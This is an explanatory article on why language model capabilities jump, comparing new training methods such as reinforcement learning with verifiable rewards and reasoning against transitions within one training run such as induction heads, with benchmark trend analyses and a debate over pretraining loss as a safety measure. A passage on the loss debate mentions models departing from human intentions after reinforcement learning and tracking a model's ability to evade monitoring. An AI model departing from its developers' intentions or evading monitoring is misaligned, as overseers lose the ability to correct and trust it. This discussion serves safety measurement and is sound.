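# Capability jumps from new training methods and from within a single training run: what interpretability could forecast

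## Two kinds of break in a capability trend

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores against time or the amount of computation used in training. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, some of these curves are regular enough to extend with a straight line. The best known tracks a model's average error in predicting text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves for this error that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

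Scores on particular tasks are less regular. A score may jump or start climbing at a new rate, and a forecast that extended the old trend then fails. This can happen because developers find a new way of training or running models. Starting in 2024, for example, they began on a large scale to reward models for answers that a computer had checked and to let them reason at length before answering. It can also happen while a single model is being trained with an unchanged method, when an ability that was missing for a long time appears within a short stretch of training. The two kinds of break are easy to confuse on a chart, but studying the inside of a model helps forecast them to different degrees.

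### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each possible token comes next. To generate text, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

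A training run is one continuous process of adjusting a network's weights by a fixed method on a chosen body of data. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run and at its end. The first and usually largest run is pretraining. The network processes an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. The pretraining loss is the network's average error in predicting unseen text.

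The product is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

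Post-training covers the runs that follow. When developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, it still learns to predict the next token, but the data are now good answers in a question-and-answer format. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT in 2022, and the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024. The largest Tülu 3 model completes the sentence about 2006 with Bush's name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Most developers also tune models to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Reinforcement learning here means training a model on scores for its own attempts, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate a given text.

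Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) swaps the learned judge for a mechanical check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name, describes a short loop: sample completions to a prompt, run a deterministic function over each, and give a reward of α if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 if it is not. The best-documented large example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its own base model with no demonstrations of reasoning at all. According to DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. For a mathematics problem a rule compared the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem a compiler ran the attempt against test cases. A further reward went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each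 attempt with the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ (the "advantage") determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, the procedure does not identify which line of the reasoning was good.

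If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, there are no differences between them for the model to learn from. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers first sample from the starting model and keep only the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. It can also take much less compute than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. A forecaster who watched only total training compute would have seen a rise of about 5%.

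RLVR at scale usually produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its performance then depends on inference-time compute, the computation spent when a model is in use. A user can raise this by allowing longer reasoning or by drawing many attempts and choosing among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, gives an example. OpenAI entered a version of o1, with further training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose which candidate programs to submit; random choice would have given about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 with the same weights, even without the selection procedure.

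Tools also change the result. A model that can call a code interpreter no longer has to do long arithmetic token by token. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that update the weights from methods that leave them alone and spend more computation at run time. It classifies independently whether the model works by itself or inside a system with tools. Developers often change several of these at once. For example, OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent on tasks that required a browser and Python, so the agent gained tools and new training at the same time.

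### What changes and what stays fixed

All of this fits in two lines. Let $C$ be capability, meaning a model's score on a task $Q$:

$$C = f(W, R, T, Q), \qquad W = g(W_0, M, s)$$

$W$ stands for the weights, $R$ for the way of running the model (how long it may reason, how many attempts it makes and how someone picks among them) and $T$ for its tools. The weights depend on the starting weights $W_0$, the training method $M$ (which here includes the data) and the number of completed training steps $s$. The method affects capability only through the weights, but it has its own letter because people can change it.

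A within-run transition is an abrupt change in a model's behaviour or internal structure as $s$ increases while $M$, $R$, $T$ and $Q$ stay the same, so only the weights change. A new-method break is a jump or a change of slope in a capability trend caused by a change in $M$, $R$ or $T$. A new $M$ also produces new weights, while a new $R$ or $T$ can be applied to weights that are years old. In both cases, the task has to stay fixed for the scores to be comparable.

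Induction heads are the standard example of a transition within a single training run. These components continue repeated patterns, so if A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely when A appears again. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved dozens of checkpoints from each of a range of language models and found that induction heads form in a narrow window early in pretraining. In the same window, the models become sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text.

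OpenAI's o1 is an example of a break caused by a new training method. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not identify the base model under o1 in its announcement, so part of the gap may come from different pretraining. R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek documented the base model and applied reinforcement learning directly to it. In a smaller example from Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, with new post-training on largely the same pretraining, and its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

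Capability can improve gradually within a new training method even when the method causes a break in the overall trend. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly, both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. The jump appears when o1 is compared with models that had neither.

A new-method break can also be mistaken for a within-run transition, as R1-Zero's training shows. DeepSeek-AI raised the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the score and the response length jumped at that step. This is a new-method break because the developers changed a setting, even though it looks like a within-run transition when plotted against training steps. DeepSeek-AI also describes an "aha moment" during training, when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it went back over its own reasoning. This counts as a within-run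 transition only if no setting changed around the same time, which the curve alone cannot show.

Abruptness over training steps is also different from abruptness across model sizes, which researchers have disputed for longer. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on their curves is a separate model. GPT-3 models, for instance, stayed near zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets a five-token answer right with probability of about $p^5$, so a steady rise in $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared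 under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported cases.

### What interpretability has to work with

Interpretability is the study of a model's weights and internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. Researchers work from a checkpoint, which lets them read every weight and record the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. These numbers are the model's activity, or activations, and they vary with the text while the weights stay fixed.

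Some interpretability methods only read a model's internal activity. For example, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether a noun in the text is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Other methods intervene by changing the activity. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains one of these, activation patching, with an example about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and stores the activity of one component, then runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and replaces that component's activity with the stored version. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component helps cause the model to produce the location. Barez and colleagues require this kind of intervention before calling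 a study mechanistic.

A benchmark measures $f$ at one setting of $R$, $T$ and $Q$, so a low score shows only that the model fails at that setting. As Barez and colleagues stress, two models may earn the same score through quite different computations. That difference might matter once someone trains both further, which is the main reason to hope that inspecting a model could reveal something about its future that its scores do not.

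Extrapolating a trend requires only a list of dates (or amounts of compute) and scores, and it assumes that whatever drove the past trend will continue. A trend line contains no information about methods, so forecasters cannot use it to tell a year in which developers refine an old method from a year in which they find a new one.

A finding from inspecting one checkpoint may not hold for another checkpoint of the same model, because components change roles as training continues. Researchers can partly address this by examining a series of checkpoints, which Kendiukhov compares to studying embryology rather than anatomy. In the notation above, a series shows how $W$ changes as $s$ increases under the method the developers used, but not what $W$ would be under a method nobody has tried.

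### Three forecasts

"Could anyone have seen the reasoning models coming?" runs together three questions, which have different answers.

One question is whether a new training method will arrive at all. That depends on what researchers invent and what companies choose to fund, and the weights of an existing model contain no record of either. A weakness found inside a model may suggest where a new method would help, but someone still has to devise the method.

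When the method will arrive is a separate question, as the history of RLVR shows. Lambert traces attempts to train language models on checked answers back to 2022, with a method called STaR, the self-taught reasoner. A reader of that work could have expected the general idea to return but not known when. Lambert's reasons for the timing include the instability of earlier reinforcement learning, a shortage of good software for it, and the models themselves, since training for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024. Inspecting the models might conceivably have shown that they were ready, but it could not have shown the state of the software or the size of a budget.

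The remaining forecast is of the capability that results from applying a new method $M'$ to a given model's starting weights $W_0$, or from running those weights in a new way. The forecaster can study $W_0$, but the forecast is conditional on $M'$. Someone has to specify the method's reward, training problems and length first, because different choices produce different models from the same weights.

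Forecasters also need to know which model a training method will be applied to, because the same method can improve one model and make another worse. Wei and colleagues describe a form of instruction tuning that made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, though other researchers soon obtained the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

How much inspecting a base model could contribute to this forecast depends largely on where the new ability comes from. One view is that post-training is mostly elicitation, meaning that it brings out what the base model can already do. Lambert compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which the team leaves alone while making the car faster through other changes over the season. If that is right, the ability, or most of its parts, should be present in the base model before the new training begins.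 But if long reinforcement learning builds things that the base model lacked, even a complete description of that model would leave out part of the result. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light post-training, and to fit frontier models less well as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

Developers can also predict a new training method's effect by trying it on a small model. Inspecting a model's internals is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than that trial or predicts the effect on the large model more accurately.

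There is more evidence about the effect of a new training method than about whether or when one will arrive. Experiments on models nearly always use a method that already exists, so almost everything laboratories have measured concerns its effect. The evidence on arrival and timing is mainly the record of what people predicted beforehand and the reasons they gave.

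## What capability records show about new methods

Test scores are the longest-running evidence on the effect of the reasoning methods, since they go back to models that predate those methods. But a single test makes a poor long-term record, because questions that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026, and scores already at the maximum cannot show progress speeding up. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two measures that cover several years of models.

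One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. As the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale and can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI applies the same approach, question by question, in an index of mathematics alone. There the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

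$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty, $a_j$ a measure of how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The other measure is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a given success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, so it should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person that long.

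### Two lines fit better than one

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether progress had sped up by comparing eight curves on four records: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. The curves include a single straight line, a line with one kink, several kinds of accelerating curve and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another option fits two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others.

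A flexible curve will always fit past data closely, so the researchers judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its error on models from the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. They also prepared the data in four ways (counting only record-setting models, for instance, or only the main numbered releases) and dropped observations to see whether the ranking changed.

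Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best across three of the four records. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump to a higher level, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fit individual records almost as well, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate.

Fitting the two lines also requires labeling each model as reasoning or non-reasoning. The earliest ECI forecasts in the comparison start from June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, so forecasters in June had no data for a second line. The two lines describe the break well and are a reasonable basis for extrapolating from 2025, but they would not have helped anyone predict the break.

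Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improve by 14 ECI points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the one for non-reasoning models is at about 132.6. This jump of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The figure is imprecise because the ranges within which Epoch AI would expect a single new model of each kind to fall overlap on that date.

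An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, allowed for a change of slope but not a jump. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, the researchers kept the 17 that had set a record and fitted two straight lines that had to meet. They tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Because 17 models is a small sample, they also refitted the lines to 2,000 resampled versions of the data. The two connected lines beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of these versions, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times.

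Growth in METR's time horizon has also sped up. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary on METR's revised figures, more recent models fit a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration in the horizon data, 40% from October 2024. Globaia reports that the longest horizon was around 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Measurements below that level are also imprecise. In the data Epoch AI used, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

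Unlike the other three records, WeirdML V2 fits a single straight line best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The record also includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so any break would be hard to detect. The three records that did accelerate draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a forecaster cannot assume that progress in legal drafting or fiction sped up at the same time.

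### How much pretraining the new methods were worth

A change of slope is hard to compare with other things a laboratory might have done. Researchers therefore often express an improvement as its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the simplest case: if a better algorithm reaches the same loss with half the compute, the gain is 2.

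For reasoning models the calculation has to go through benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, does it in three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve $S$ that gives the benchmark score expected for each amount of pretraining compute.
2. Take the score $y$ of a reasoning model and read the curve backwards, which gives the compute $S^{-1}(y)$ that an ordinary model would have needed to reach that score.
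3. Divide by the compute $C_0$ that the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart actually used.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{S^{-1}(y)}{C_0}$$

Pretraining alone would have needed about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that GPT-4o's training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, which puts the total needed at roughly $3.4 \times 10^{26}$. Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores, so both numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

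The gain centres on about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, across three science and mathematics tests and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It varies widely between tests. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget gained four times as much on mock AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also makes it possible to separate the effects of training and thinking time, because users can switch off its extended thinking without changing the weights. Epoch AI computed the gain over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, then divided one by the other. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means about threefold from the new training and threefold from longer thinking. The separation is imperfect because, even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes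 two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies the output by a further 10 to 20.

The method also underestimates the gains of reasoning models. Later models in a family had better pretraining algorithms as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if compute alone produced the improvement. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. For very large gains, the estimate also describes a pretraining run that couldn't be done, because not enough text exists.

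Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which it had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which a model guesses a photograph's location, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found little improvement in personal writing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o. Reasoning tends to help on tasks with checkable answers, but o1 also beat the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, and reasoning models do better on at least one visual benchmark. Epoch AI concludes that it remains hard to predict how much reasoning will improve performance on a given task. Benchmarks also overrepresent closed questions with checkable answers, so the 10% figure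 probably understates how often reasoning fails to help in ordinary work.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

All of these estimates depend on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was developed from. At the end of 2026, two laboratories published data that make those guesses much more reliable.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. For an unseen text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

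$$L(W_0) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_{W_0}(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, so the two carry the same information. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On that view, companies should track progress in prediction and could use it as a shared safety measure. Each would commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026)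 adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan accepts that pretraining loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The evidence is a set of models with nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines public and internal benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, tabulates the values. The last column of the table below gives Epoch AI's own index for the same models.

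| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | " | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | " | 140 | 141.8 |

The two indices agree to within about two points, so the pattern does not come from Anthropic's choice of internal tests. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 15.5 points while the loss did not change. GPT-4.5's base model was clearly better than GPT-4o's, which added 10 points, but GPT-4.5 still scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 150.

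This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the public record, but reinforcement learning is not the only difference between the models. o1 and o3 also produce much longer chains of thought, so the comparison changes both the weights and how they are run. Equal loss also does not prove that two products share a base model, because OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, and two base models could predict that code equally well but differ in mathematics. Epoch AI considers it possible that o3 was trained from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

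The evidence is clearer for DeepSeek's models, which are documented. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, trained from the same base model, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year's progress at the old rate. It took roughly 18% more training compute by Epoch AI's estimates, or about 5% more by Lambert's figures for processor hours. The true gain may be larger, since DeepSeek had already trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1.

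Loss misses these gains because it depends only on the starting weights $W_0$, whereas reinforcement learning turns $W_0$ into new weights and long thinking changes $R$, the way the weights are run. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all started from one base model, any measurement of that base model, whether its loss or a complete map of its internal mechanisms, would give the same result for all three. No property of the base model alone could then predict their different scores of 127, 142.5 and 149.

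凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument, based on the same numbers, that a regulatory limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also evade a limit easily by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. They would also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions; Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

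Pachocki and overfeed.news disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and overfeed.news cites the post's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. They disagree about how much reinforcement learning can achieve without a better base model. The equal-loss pairs show that it achieved a great deal between 2024 and 2025. The pairs don't show whether o3's successors could have kept improving at a loss of 0.90, because OpenAI also improved its base models. The answer depends partly on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

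### When pretraining itself breaks the trend

Pachocki's data also contain a break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on it.

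This is consistent with the regularity of loss curves, because those curves plot loss against compute, while Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot it against time. If a company suddenly uses far more compute, loss can fall sharply from one month to the next while still following its usual curve. A new training method is therefore only one possible cause of a break in the trend over time.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers what the author calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then ran several successively larger training runs on computing capacity that it had not been able to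 use before. The timing fits, since the largest runs take an estimated three to four months and gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. If this is right, the steep line is a period of catching up, and the loss should return to a slower rate of decline once the backlog is gone.

Another possible explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research, which would produce a lasting acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report on Anthropic. That report found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. However, it covers a different company and uses a different measure, and a twofold increase is much smaller than a sevenfold one.

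Higher spending seems to be only part of the explanation, at least at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's own loss curve, an unreleased model from November 2026 shows a large further drop in loss. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, two years earlier, took more than a third of that number. Falling loss with such modest compute suggests that training has become more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR as saying that gains in compute efficiency, rather than in total compute, are a very large part of the current acceleration.

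The way OpenAI measures loss may also explain part of the result. It tests on a fixed sample of its own code, and newer models may have trained on more text that resembles that sample. Measuring loss on novels or court judgments over the same months would help rule this out.

Surprisingly, the sevenfold break is barely visible in the ECI. The best scores rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. No model beat the June score in Epoch AI's data, which end on 1 September and so exclude later releases such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A strained index may also be slow to reflect improvements near its top. Still, loss fell steeply while scores kept rising at about their earlier pace, which is the reverse of the equal-loss pairs, where scores rose without a change in loss.

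### Did reasoning training cause the 2024 break?

Progress seems to have sped up too early for reasoning models to be the cause. Epoch AI's best estimate for when the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster is April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the end of the 90% interval, 19 August, is before that release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in METR's data in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without chain-of-thought reasoning already lie on it.

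Part of the discrepancy arises because the kinked line has to be continuous. If capabilities jumped in September and then rose more steeply, the best-fitting continuous line would start its steeper slope before September. Epoch AI's later pair of lines, which allows a jump, shows how large this effect can be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any model on it existed. A September jump would therefore produce an estimated kink in about the spring of 2024. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, gives the opposite caution, that real accelerations may be more gradual than any single breakpoint implies.

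Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Among the record-setters that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 thirteen months later, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 after another ten and a half months. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but if the pattern is real, something other than long reasoning improved models from the spring of 2024. Better pretraining is one possibility, and GPT-4.5's lower loss supports it. Another is that reasoning models helped indirectly, as when DeepSeek trained V3 on the output of an early R1. Epoch AI warns that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is a proxy for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more compute at run time, heavier reinforcement learning in post-training, and visible reasoning.

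In a November 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving faster, overtook the rest and became the frontier. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. If each company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning when it was ready, we would expect one doubling per company, at different times.

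On this reading, Anthropic's break is the same event, only later, and there is less need for METR's explanation that AI is doing AI research. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits METR's chart of Anthropic models another way, with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The trend has too few points to rule out any of the three accounts.

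The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both depend heavily on programming tasks. Test designers write tasks just beyond the reach of current models, and developers then train for tasks of that kind. If this inflated scores from 2024 onwards, both records would show an acceleration that did not reflect general improvement. The ECI's units may also be uneven. The step from 130 to 140 may not represent as much ability as the step from 120 to 130, and stretching the upper part of a scale can make steady progress look like acceleration.

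The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends is some evidence against a stretched scale. Both companies had models in the same range of scores in 2024, so a distortion in that range should have bent both trends at once. This difference doesn't address the narrower worry about which tasks the tests contain. WeirdML V2, whose tasks are least like those that developers train on, is the one record whose trend stayed straight.

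People who accept the attribution still disagree about how long the effect will last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the faster METR trend may reflect reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. Growth would then return to the older rate, leaving progress less than a year ahead of the long-term trend. The lead on the ECI is already larger. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extrapolated non-reasoning line. That is nearly three years of progress at the old pace, though an unknown part of it comes from better pretraining.

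## What checkpoints show about transitions inside one training run

A benchmark shows a jump in capability only after someone has trained the model that causes it. Within a single training run, researchers can save the weights as often as they like and look for internal changes that come before a change in behaviour. Interpretability has its best record here, though people use "prediction" to mean three different things. Researchers detect a transition when they find it afterwards in saved checkpoints, track it when they follow a quantity that changes during it, and forecast it when they say in advance when it will happen and could turn out to be wrong.

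Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede behavioural ones is retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism, worked out what to measure, and then measured it in earlier checkpoints.

### Induction heads

Language models move information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies in information from them in proportion. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, depends on another head in an earlier layer. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token:

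1. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds to each token's activity a record of the token before it. The activity at "sat" now includes the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the final "cat", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "sat" matches, so "sat" gets most of the weight.
3. The head's output raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

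This works for any tokens, so researchers can test for it with a random sequence repeated twice, where knowing English doesn't help. An ordinary model needs at least two layers to do this, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. To measure how well a model used earlier text, they compared its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the loss was lower on the 500th token by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to about 0.4 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap then stayed there for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. For the largest models, the growth took place in the first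 1% to 2% of the run.

Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump, the only place where its curve was not convex. Individual predictions changed as they would if a copying mechanism had formed. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

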